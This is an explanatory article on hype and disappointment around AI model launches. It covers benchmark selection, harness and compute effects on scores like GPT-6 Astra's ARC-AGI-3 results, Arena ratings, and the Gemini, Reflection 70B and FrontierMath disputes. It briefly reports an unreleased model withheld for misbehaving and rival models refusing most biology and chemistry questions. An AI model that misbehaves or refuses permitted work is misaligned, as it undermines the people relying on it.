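# Hype and disappointment in AI model launches, and trust in public evaluation

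## What is the release, hype and disappointment cycle?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta develop large language models, programs that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on request. They release new versions often, each with launch claims, which are the developer's statements about what the model can do. Most launch claims are based on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by votes.

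The release-hype-disappointment cycle is a repeated sequence in which a developer releases a model with strong claims, excitement follows, and later tests or use fall short of what people expected. In full it runs as follows:

1. The developer promotes the model before the public can use it.
2. The developer releases the model with a table of benchmark scores.
3. Reviewers and early users publish first impressions.
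4. Independent scores appear, meaning results that someone other than the developer obtained.
5. People dispute the claims or the tests, and somebody may issue a correction.
6. The next model comes out, often before the dispute has ended.

Real launches are less orderly than the list. For example, testers with early access often publish on the day of release, so independent scores reach most people before they can try the model. Practitioners have complained in interviews that the repeated cycle makes rankings hard to believe. How fair that complaint is depends on what goes wrong in a launch, and a single case shows several possible problems.

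### One launch: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Earlier that week, it had begun promoting the model by saying that it was coming soon and that only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Such a restriction is a safety measure, but it also advertises how strong the model is. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra was AGI.

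On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". OpenAI reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems close to research level; 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks; and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must work out. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" these tests. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation is an achievement for the developer, but it makes Astra harder to compare with its successor, which can improve on a score of 98% by at most two points.

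The ARC-AGI-3 figure also depends on the harness, the software that controls a model's prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the foundation's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000. With a "provider adapter" harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. OpenAI had described the effect five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all six levels with the two settings on, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past level one.

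The better harness isn't necessarily a trick, because customers can use it too. The 99.9% score may therefore describe the product more fairly, while 62.7% is the fairer basis for comparing it with rivals on common terms. For a similar reason, Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, lists Terminal-Bench scores for each combination of model and agent software rather than for models alone. Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line.

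First impressions of Astra were based mostly on this table. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote *GPT‑6 Astra* on launch day without having had access to the model, and noted the harness and that OpenAI had reported most of the scores itself. *GPT-6 Astra贵了2.5倍，但我却没看到期待中的提升* ("GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much, but I did not see the improvement I expected"), published by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), is by a reviewer who had looked forward to GPT-6 more than to any other recent release. The reviewer had not used Astra either, and was disappointed by its price, its narrow lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in programming, and a third-party ranking.

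That ranking was the Intelligence Index, a composite index that combines several benchmarks into a single score. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, publishes it. On launch day Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. So within a day of the "generational leap", the best-known outside measure showed no gain over the previous model. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that a second independent tester, Vals AI, had also found no major advance.

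On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, as saturated and added two tests of professional work. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train for, to 40%. On the new version Astra led Sol by 4 points. Artificial Analysis revised the index again within days, and by 9 September Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied for first place at 53, with Sol at 47. Although the model had not changed, Astra's gain over its predecessor had gone from zero to 6 points in six days.

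The timing raises the suspicion that Artificial Analysis changed its index until the result looked right. The firm said it had planned the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable through the big launches. Using harder tests and more private ones is defensible on its own merits, and the first revision still left Astra behind Fable. Even so, an awkward result could have hastened the change.

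The weights show how much a composite score depends on choices like these. In the 9 September version of Artificial Analysis's index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% and avoiding false answers for 5%. Astra scored 19 percentage points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench, and the hallucination rate, the firm's measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, fell from 92% to 51%. If the index is a plain weighted average, these differences contribute about 1.9 and 2.1 points, or roughly two thirds of the total gain. Someone who doesn't need a terminal agent could reasonably choose other weights and see a smaller gain.

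Independent testing found a smaller lead for Astra than OpenAI reported on some benchmarks and a larger one on others. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, 爱范儿 calculated from OpenAI's figures that Astra scored 2.3 times as high as Sol. Artificial Analysis, which ran a private set of tasks and gave partial credit, scored Astra at 69% and Sol at 60%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's table put Astra only 3.4% ahead of Fable 5.1, while the independent result showed a larger lead, 59% to 52%.

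All these scores were for Astra at its highest setting for test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses to answer. OpenAI lets customers choose among five levels. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 43 on the lowest level and 57 on the highest. The average cost of a task rose from $1.42 to $6.24, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and the time rose from under 4 minutes to 22. A customer who pays for the low setting and expects the launch scores will be disappointed, even if those scores were reported accurately.

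OpenAI launched the next release, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* promised "near-Astra intelligence for a fifth of the price". In this case, independent testing by Artificial Analysis supported the claim, placing the new model 1 point below Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task. OpenAI had also planned a GPT-6.1 Astra but did not release it alongside Sol. According to Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, the company had sent that model back for misbehaving.

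### How votes become ratings

Composite indices grade answers against a standard, while Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), the best-known leaderboard of another type, uses votes from the public. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Each vote records only one person's preference between two answers, so the site needs a way to turn many votes into a ranking.

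The usual method gives every model a rating R and assumes that the difference between two ratings fixes how often people prefer one model to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose A leads B by 50 points. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, and 1/(1 + 0.75) is about 0.57, so people should prefer A in about 57% of comparisons. That share is 51% for a lead of 10 points, 64% for 100 points and 91% for 400 points. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 200 to every rating would not change them.

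The Elo system, which chess federations use, applies this formula one game at a time. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. This suits chess players because their strength changes. A model with fixed weights does not improve between votes, so it makes more sense to use all the votes at once and find the ratings that make them most probable. This is the Bradley-Terry model, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena says its scores come from a regression that reweights the votes so that a model does not gain or lose from appearing more often than others.

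Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes. A thousand votes between two evenly matched models determine the win rate to within about 3 percentage points either way, or about 22 rating points, so small gaps near the top of a new ranking mean little. Even with more votes, a model's single rating averages over whatever visitors ask, and it measures which answers they prefer, which may not be the correct ones.

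Developers can also test several variants of an unreleased model on the site at once, under anonymous names, and receive the results privately. Arena marks scores from this testing as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after release. Private testing predates the current rules and became controversial after Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025.

### Who makes the claims, and what they gain

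Developers have the most obvious interest in launch claims, because those claims sell their models. They also have the most information, because they see every evaluation run, including the ones they do not publish.

Benchmark authors gain when developers use their test. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called it "the best model we've ever tested". The endorsement helps OpenAI, and it helps ARC Prize by associating its benchmark with a famous model's success. But the foundation was not simply promoting OpenAI, since it published the lower score beside the higher one and declined to call Astra AGI. Some benchmark authors are companies that sell products related to what they measure. Zapier, for example, built AutomationBench and sells workflow automation.

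Independent testers depend on people using their results. Artificial Analysis offers data products alongside its free rankings, and it promotes its index as "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". Testers risk irrelevance if their results contradict the general impression of a model, but they add nothing if they always confirm the developer's claims, so their incentives are mixed. They also have an incentive to publish quickly, because a score matters most on the day of the launch.

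Arena's voters get to use the models, and developers get conversation data from tests of their unreleased models. Ordinary users pay for the model and live with its mistakes, so they benefit most from judging it correctly, though they gain least from publishing their opinions. Their experience is the most direct evidence of whether a model is useful, but it is also the hardest to combine because every user has different tasks and few keep a record of them.

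### How fast models come out

In September 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after only a week, as Artificial Analysis noted. GPT-6 Sol had scored only 1 point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's index, though at half the price. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, Artificial Analysis said the company's releases were still accelerating and called the new model's gain over Gemini 4 Carbon small. Launches also cluster, and Anthropic, Google and Meta all updated leading models in the same week as Astra.

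Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recorded fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, with industry responsible for over 90% of them. A summary of the index by Fudan University puts the 2025 total at 95, or nearly two a week. The count includes only models that its compilers judge notable, and it stops before the autumn of 2026, so it does not contradict the quick succession of models at OpenAI and Google. But it suggests that releases seem endless partly because a few large companies update their products often, and less because the number of important models is growing across the field.

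The pace of releases affects the cycle because checking a model's results takes time. Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in the six days after Astra's release, and GPT-6 Sol was replaced after barely more than six days. If new models replace old ones weekly, people will judge most of them by the launch table and the first outside score, and corrections will often come after the developer has replaced the model.

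Saturation has the same effect, since testers must keep changing the tests. Epoch AI launched a composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in October 2025 because single benchmarks were saturating and no longer compared the leading models well. It requires at least four benchmark scores per model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. An index like this can remain useful after any one of its tests saturates, but it is harder for an outsider to interpret.

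### False, misleading and disappointing claims

People who call a launch "hype" may mean that a claim was false, that it was true but misleading, or that it was true but they had hoped for more. Each complaint requires different evidence.

A claim is false if the model did not do what the developer stated under the conditions stated. The usual way to check is to rerun the test. Astra's 99.9% result passes this check because ARC Prize reported the same figure. If OpenAI had presented 99.9% as the result with the standard harness, the claim would have been false. The claim "the world's most intelligent model" is harder to judge because it isn't tied to a specific test. It conflicted with the Artificial Analysis index on launch day, but six days later Astra shared first place there.

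A true claim is misleading when it leads a reasonable reader to a wrong conclusion. After the launch, a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely. Both numbers are correct, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the provider adapter. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol, but a smaller one than the original comparison suggested. TNW, a technology news site, admitted that its own launch coverage had included the mismatched scores. Rerunning either test would not have exposed the problem; readers had to check whether both runs took place under the same conditions.

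A true claim disappoints when the improvement is real and fairly described but smaller, more expensive or less useful than people expected. 爱范儿's review is mostly a complaint of this kind. The reviewer accepted OpenAI's numbers and credited Astra with clear gains in computer use and automation, but thought they were too little for 2.5 times the price per token. The reviewer left open whether the rankings had missed the improvement or the improvement was limited. The revised index soon gave some support to the idea that the rankings had missed part of it. It would have been a mistake to treat the original result as proof of a false claim, or to blame the reviewer, who had read the only independent scores available.

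## When did contested launches become common, and is this an ordinary hype cycle?

Disputes like the one over GPT-6 Astra go back several years. Nobody seems to have counted them by year, so any starting date is a judgement. In November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Meta took down its public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it invented facts. By about autumn 2024, the programmer Maxim Saplin was complaining in *Gen AI Hype* that a new open model with record scores appeared every week or two, and that the records made little difference in actual use. Two launches from this period, one by Google and one by a small startup, are well documented.

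### Google's Gemini, December 2023

Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023. Fortune (2023) described the company as normally more measured than its competitors, but behind OpenAI. Google made its strongest claims about Gemini Ultra, the largest of the three models. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote that Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks and was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with a score of 90.0%. Most customers could not use Ultra until 2024.

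On its Gemini page, Google set Ultra's 90.0% beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a note that the earlier result used a different prompting technique. The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gave enough figures to show how much the technique mattered:

| How the model answered MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Single most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
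| 32 answers with written reasoning | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 answers with reasoning, and a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

The method in the last row was new. The model answers each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning. If enough answers agree, the majority answer counts. Otherwise the model falls back on the single answer it would have given without reasoning. Google used a separate set of questions to choose the required level of agreement for each model, so GPT-4 also got the benefit of the method. But the fallback added 5 points to Gemini's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's.

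Google's 90.0% was therefore accurate, and Ultra led GPT-4 when both used the new method, which takes 32 attempts at each question. That lead was about 2.7 points instead of the advertised 3.6, and it is of little use to a customer who asks a question only once. Ultra was behind GPT-4 with each of the other three methods.

The claim about human experts was also weaker than it sounded. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimated expert performance at 89.8%, and Ultra scored 90.04%. With about 14,000 questions on the test, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about half a point either way. Even if the expert estimate was exactly right, the 0.24-point gap is too small to show that Ultra did better than the experts.

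In other ways *Gemini* was quite candid. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it listed Ultra's 87.8% next to GPT-4's 95.3%. It then reported that a hundred extra training steps on web text matching the benchmark's training set raised Ultra's score to 96.0%. GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the same setting. Google used the result to argue that the benchmark was unreliable, rather than advertising the higher score.

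The demonstration video was harder to defend. In *Hands-on with Gemini*, a person appears to talk with the model while drawing, handling objects and playing games, and Gemini replies at once. The video's description said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google had given Gemini still images and typed prompts, rather than speech or video.

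Chen (2023), a Google creative director, had published many of the prompts in *How it's Made* on the day of the launch. According to Chen, Gemini followed a ball under three shuffled cups only after receiving typed instructions and two worked examples, each with the ball's new position written out. It still sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped. In another scene, Gemini seems to invent a geography game when the person puts down a map and asks for an idea. In Chen's account, the person supplied the rules and examples of a wrong and a right guess.

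Google answered that the prompts and outputs were real and that it had made the video to "inspire developers". Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, repeated this and posted a demonstration in which images and typed prompts gave similar results. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) accepted that the underlying abilities existed. But the live conversation, which would have impressed viewers most, did not exist. Some Google employees also objected, according to press reports that The Decoder summarised, and one said the video made impressive results look easier to get than they were.

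### Reflection 70B, September 2024

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He said HyperWrite had further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to check its draft answers for mistakes and correct them. Anyone could download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. VentureBeat's launch article repeated the claim and began "There's a new king in town".

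Two days later Artificial Analysis reported that the downloaded model scored the same on MMLU as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B. If HyperWrite had started from Llama 3.1, its extra training had apparently made the model worse. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave selected testers access to a private version. Artificial Analysis found this version impressive but below the original claims, VentureBeat (2024) reported. It also could not tell which model it was testing, according to the same report. Users found signs that the private service sometimes passed their requests to Anthropic's Claude.

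Shumer apologised on 10 September for having got "ahead of myself". Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied using Claude but admitted that he could not reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. About a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem, new weights and the evaluation code. A bug in the original code had inflated some results. VentureBeat (2024) listed both sets of scores:

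| Benchmark | At launch | Post-mortem | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

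The revised scores are still high, but they do not fully vindicate the launch. They apply to the files that Chaudhary released in October, and critics pointed out that a month was long enough to train another model. The evidence shows that Shumer and Chaudhary announced results from faulty code without checking that other people could download and run the model, but it does not establish fraud. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reported that Shumer conceded the model had not achieved the original scores.

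Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, was pleased that so many people had tried to reproduce the results at once, and called it "science acting correctly". The correction was fast, and it was possible because the weights were public. Nobody could download Gemini Ultra, so its critics had to rely on Google's documents. The original claim still spread before it was corrected. Saplin describes a YouTuber with 330,000 subscribers who interviewed Shumer and, a few days later, had to record a video explaining how that had happened.

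### From shared tasks to company posts

In both cases a company measured its own model and published the result. Research on speech and image recognition had long relied instead on shared tasks, in which an organiser released training data, kept the test answers secret, and scored every entry with the same program. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made this a regular part of its speech research in the 1980s, and a government standards institute did the scoring. The ImageNet competition did the same for image recognition from 2010. It also limited how often a team could submit, because a team that keeps trying will eventually get a good score by luck. In 2015 the organisers barred the Chinese company Baidu for a year because it had used extra accounts to get around the limit.

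Researchers also published their methods in papers, which other specialists reviewed. This was a weaker check because reviewers seldom reran experiments, but they could ask for fairer comparisons before publication.

This changed as language models became products. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and computing budget, citing competition and safety. Google did the same with Gemini, whose technical report lists the computing requirements and model statistics as "Not reported". Companies could now publish results on the day of release, often on more benchmarks than a typical research paper covered. But no outsider had to agree to the test conditions, count the attempts or see the results before the public did.

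A neutral scorer would probably have prevented much of both disputes by prompting Gemini and GPT-4 in the same way and running the Reflection files before anyone announced a record. It would also have settled smaller discrepancies. Saplin reran a programming test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and got 19.2%, compared with the published 29.6%. Without an agreed procedure, Saplin could not tell whether Alibaba had picked a favourable result or the two runs had used different subsets of the tasks.

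### Gartner's hype cycle

People usually call this sort of overstatement and disappointment a hype cycle, after a model that the consultancy Gartner introduced in the 1990s. In the model, expectations of a technology climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early projects fail, and then recover more slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner presents the curve as a view of how a technology will develop, to help clients decide whether to invest early or wait.

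The evidence for Gartner's hype cycle curve is weak. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, studied Gartner's energy reports from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them, including solar panels, they compared the curve with counts of news articles and web searches. They strongly criticised the approach and recommended that Gartner support it with a mathematical model. Three technologies are a small sample, and people may search for a technology because it is failing. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. The two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent, but they give good reason not to treat the curve as a forecast.

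Applying the hype cycle to AI also requires deciding what counts as the technology. The curve may roughly fit generative AI as a whole. Gartner placed generative AI at the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025, the year GPT-5 disappointed many users. The curve plots expectations, so the continued rise in companies' AI spending in 2025 does not refute it. It is hard to say what evidence would refute it, which is why Steinert and Leifer wanted a measurable version.

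Gartner's hype cycle doesn't fit model launches if each model is a separate technology. The cycle's recovery phase depends on people learning to use something that stays around, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week.

Repeated disappointment is also compatible with steady progress. Suppose each new model scores 10 points higher than the last, but promotion leads people to expect 15. Every launch then falls 5 points short of expectations, although every model is the best so far. Actual gains have often been larger. *Beyond the AI hype*, by the European think tank CFG, reports that the best score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 58% in 2022 to 91.1% in January 2025. GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 was larger still, even with the standard harness.

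CFG argues more broadly that AI differs from earlier hyped technologies, such as virtual reality, because it can do intellectual work and speed up its own development. The argument is plausible, but some of its evidence is unreliable. CFG cites a study in which scientists using AI discovered 44% more materials. MIT, where the study's author had been a student, disavowed it in 2025 because the university had no confidence in the data. Optimistic claims about AI's usefulness should be checked as carefully as launch scores.

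On Gartner's curve, people expect too much once and then learn from it. In the example above, they would have to expect too much at every launch, so something must keep raising their expectations again.

### Promises that work before they come true

*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente, offers an explanation. It describes how a promise about a technology can attract money and allies, guide what people work on, and put pressure on competitors to respond, all before anyone knows whether the promise will come true. In this account, once enough people have accepted the promise, the developer and its partners must try to deliver it.

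Google's defence of its video fits this account, since the company said the purpose was to inspire developers. A week after the launch, developers could start building with Gemini Pro, a smaller model than the one with the record scores. The video was more than an empty boast, even if it wasn't honest, because Google also worked towards what it had shown. By 2025, people could talk to Gemini about live video from their phones.

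Reflection 70B attracted allies within days. Yuchen Jin's company, Hyperbolic Labs, worked hard to host the model. Shumer publicly credited Glaive's data for the results, and only later disclosed having invested in Glaive. Shumer also promised a larger model for the following week. When testers could not reproduce the scores, Jin became one of the critics, so the claims brought criticism as well as support. The criticism came quickly because people could test the model, whereas a claim that a company is close to AGI can keep attracting support for years.

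This theory explains repeated hype better than Gartner's curve does. Each launch is a new chance to recruit customers and investors, and a company that stays modest while its competitors boast may lose both. But the theory is even harder to refute, because almost any enthusiastic announcement will attract somebody. It also doesn't show that exaggeration was necessary, since Google might have won as many developers with a video that included the typed prompts.

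### What happened in the AI winters

Funders have cut support for AI out of disappointment before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and Britain then cut most of its funding for AI research. In the United States, DARPA let its speech-understanding programme lapse in 1976, although one system, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, had met the official targets. Harpy recognised about a thousand words, but only in sentences that followed a narrow grammar, and people disagreed about how much its success proved, much as they do about benchmark results today.

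A second collapse came in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, and many found them costly to maintain. The market for the special computers that ran these programs failed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. DARPA also cut its AI spending again. These periods are known as "AI winters", though the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first winter, arguing that the field kept growing through the 1970s despite the cuts.

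In the 1970s a few government agencies paid for most AI research, so one critical report or a change of mind at DARPA could end a whole line of work. Today a customer who is disappointed with one company's model can switch to a competitor's, and the money stays in the industry. AI companies also have sales. CFG puts Microsoft's AI revenue for 2024 at over $10 billion and OpenAI's expected revenue at $3.7 billion. These differences help explain why launches can keep disappointing people without causing another AI winter.

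A new collapse is still possible. By CFG's figures, investors valued OpenAI at about 46 times its revenue, compared with about 12 times for software companies in general. That valuation depends on rapid growth, so a collapse would more likely begin with doubts about sales than with a disputed benchmark.

The earlier cuts did lead to better testing. When DARPA returned to speech research in the 1980s, it used neutral scoring partly to reassure sceptics that reported progress was real. It could require this scoring because it funded the work. The investors who fund today's models gain from impressive launches, at least in the short run, so they have less reason to require neutral scoring.

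## How can a launch score be accurate and still mislead?

Without a neutral scorer, the developer decides which benchmarks to publish, how much computation the model may use, which harness controls it and which tasks count. These choices can mislead readers about how the model compares with others even when every number is accurate. Google's 90.0% for Gemini Ultra was an early example. Most of the well-documented later examples come from OpenAI, probably in part because outsiders check its launches closely and its footnotes often contain details they can check.

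### Which benchmarks the developer shows

If two equally good models are tested on the same 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance. If each developer publishes only the benchmarks its own model won, both launch tables will show the developer's model ahead on every benchmark, and every number will be correct. Readers can't detect this selective reporting from the table alone.

Outsiders can count the benchmarks that developers report, though they rarely see the results that developers leave out. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the press releases and blog posts for 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 prominent developers, four of them Chinese. Of these releases, 112 named at least one benchmark. The developers used 231 different benchmarks, but 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one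 developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most popular benchmark, a school mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

The 63.2% is a share of benchmarks rather than of published scores, so an obscure test that one company used once counts as much as AIME 2025. If ten developers each published scores on seven benchmarks they all shared and three that nobody else used, 30 of the 37 benchmarks (81%) would have only one user, yet readers could compare 70% of each developer's scores. The dataset also includes models for images, audio and video, which need different tests, and benchmarks from late 2025 had little time to spread. The figure therefore doesn't measure cherry-picking, although comparing developers is clearly harder than it should be.

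The labels companies give to benchmarks can mislead readers more directly. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and its creators describe it as one, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements using it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader comparing two companies' "reasoning" scores may therefore be comparing a score on a programming test with a score on a science exam.

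Developers also write some of the tests. The dataset has 36 benchmarks that a developer wholly or partly created and then used on its own model, and just over half of these came out in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A company may have a good reason to write a test, such as when no existing one covers a new skill. But it sees the tasks before its competitors do, and it can look at the scores before deciding whether to publish the test.

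Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their data show that developers choose and label benchmarks inconsistently, but not why, because the researchers had no access to results that companies held back.

The launch table for GPT-6 Astra looks only partly cherry-picked. OpenAI included some results on which Astra lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. But 13 rows had no score for any other company's model. For three of them, all in biology and chemistry, OpenAI explained that the Fable models refuse most of the questions. Many of the other ten were OpenAI's own tests, which its competitors may have been unable to run.

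### How much computation the model uses, and which version takes the test

Models usually score higher when they reason for longer or get several attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. With four attempts, it solved 68.7%. If every task were equally hard, four attempts would have raised the score to 96%, but some tasks were beyond the model however often it tried. The 13-point gain is still larger than the gap between many competing models. OpenAI gave both figures for Astra too, 88.0% and 99.2%, so readers could compare the models on the same number of attempts.

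OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024. The company tested it on FrontierMath, which then consisted of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored "a shade over 25%", while earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored under 2%. In the presentation, OpenAI's Mark Chen said the result came from "aggressive" test-time compute settings. OpenAI's chart also included a lower score of roughly 10% for o3, but the higher one made the news.

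OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, which had built FrontierMath, tested the released model and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used a stronger harness, more computation, or a different set of questions. OpenAI had used an early version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch used a later one with 290. Another reason soon emerged when ARC Prize, which had tested the December model on its own puzzles, said the released model was different and smaller. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released version for speed and ordinary use, so its benchmark results might differ.

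The computation, the model and the questions had all changed, and possibly the harness too. Nobody has published a test that varies only one of them, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the 15-point gap. *Behind the Numbers* (2025), a blog post on the discrepancy, argued that the gap didn't mean OpenAI had lied. That seems right, since the lower score was in the December chart. The 25% result hasn't been refuted, but nobody outside the company could check it by rerunning the test, because OpenAI never sold the model that achieved it.

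The high figure for o3 later made GPT-5 look like a smaller improvement. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), which OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, gave FrontierMath scores of 26.3% for GPT-5 and 15.8% for o3, with both models allowed to run Python code. Anybody who remembered "over 25%" for o3 would have concluded that OpenAI had improved by about one point in eight months. The gain over the o3 that customers could use was 10.5 points.

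### Who paid for FrontierMath

A second problem with the o3 claim was that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. This became public only on the day of the preview, and the details followed a month later. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which formed the core of FrontierMath. OpenAI owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the questions.

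Epoch's contract barred it from publicly naming OpenAI without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only shortly before the o3 preview. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that many of them had not known. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that started the dispute, noted that the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI's support. Some mathematicians might have declined the work if they had known who would own it.

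OpenAI had access to the answers and could have trained on them, which would have made the 25% score worthless, but there is no good evidence that it did. Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI against using the problems for training, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all. Epoch's project lead believed the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run the holdout test.

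The later score of 10% doesn't settle the matter either. A model that had memorised the answers would do worse on newly added problems, and the released o3 did do worse on the larger set. But a model that hadn't memorised them would also do worse if it were smaller, had less computing time, or faced harder questions. The dispute does show that FrontierMath was less independent than readers of the launch claim had reason to think. Its selling point was that its questions were secret, and a verbal promise is weak protection for that secrecy.

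Epoch AI promised to disclose any future arrangements of this kind from the start. Its funding page now lists its paid work for OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, and its evaluations for Google DeepMind. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it lets readers take the conflict into account.

### What the harness adds

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. On each turn, it sends the model a text version of the screen. The model reasons privately and chooses an action, the game changes, and the harness sends the next screen. Nobody tells the model the rules, so it has to remember what it has worked out.

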